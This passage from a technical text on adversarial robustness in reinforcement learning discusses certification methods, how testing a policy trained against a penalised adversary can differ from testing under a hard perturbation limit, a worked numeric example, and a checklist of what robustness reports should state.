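Other certificates do examine the policy's actions. CROP (Wu et al., 2022), for example, searches through the action changes that an adversary could cause. This can give tighter bounds, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of steps. If the adversary can choose between two actions at every step, there are over a million sequences after 20 steps.

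### Testing a policy trained against a penalised adversary

An attack temperature also complicates measurement, because the adversary used in training may differ from the one used in testing. Nakanishi and colleagues train VALT-SOFT against a penalised adversary but test it with attacks constrained only by the hard limit $\varepsilon$.

Suppose three observations are equally likely under the prior. Policy A has values of 10, 10 and 2 for them, and policy B has a value of 5 for each.

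| Adversary | A, expected return | A, soft value | B, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 7.33 | 7.33 | 5 |
| $\tau=10$ | 5.79 | 6.57 | 5 |
| $\tau=5$ | 4.30 | 5.80 | 5 |
| $\tau=2$ | 2.28 | 4.13 | 5 |
| Hard limit | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Training that maximises the soft value at $\tau=5$ selects A, but B scores higher on a hard-limit test. A's poor test result would not mean training had failed, since A is the better policy for the training objective. Even at $\tau=5$, the ranking depends on the measure, because A's soft value includes a penalty of 1.50.

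Since the strength of an attack at a given $\tau$ differs between agents, a paper should also report the KL divergence between the adversary's perturbation distribution and the prior. It is more informative to test every policy under the same series of attacks, from unselected noise through several temperatures to the hard limit, and to report the plain return for each. Designers can then use the results for unselected noise if they expect sensor noise, or those for the hard limit if they expect a deliberate attacker.

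### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a measured gap only if the report includes the following:

- The perturbation set, including the units of $\varepsilon$ and whether it limits each step or the whole episode.
- The attack families, their training algorithms and settings, the number of attackers, and what they know about the agent.
- The number of agents trained, the rule for choosing the reported one, and whether the final attackers also took part in that choice.
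- The unperturbed and attacked returns of the same agent, with the same rule for choosing actions and the same discounting.
- The mean return on new episodes under the worst attacker found, with its standard error.
- A certified lower bound for the same policy and perturbation set, with its confidence level, if one exists.
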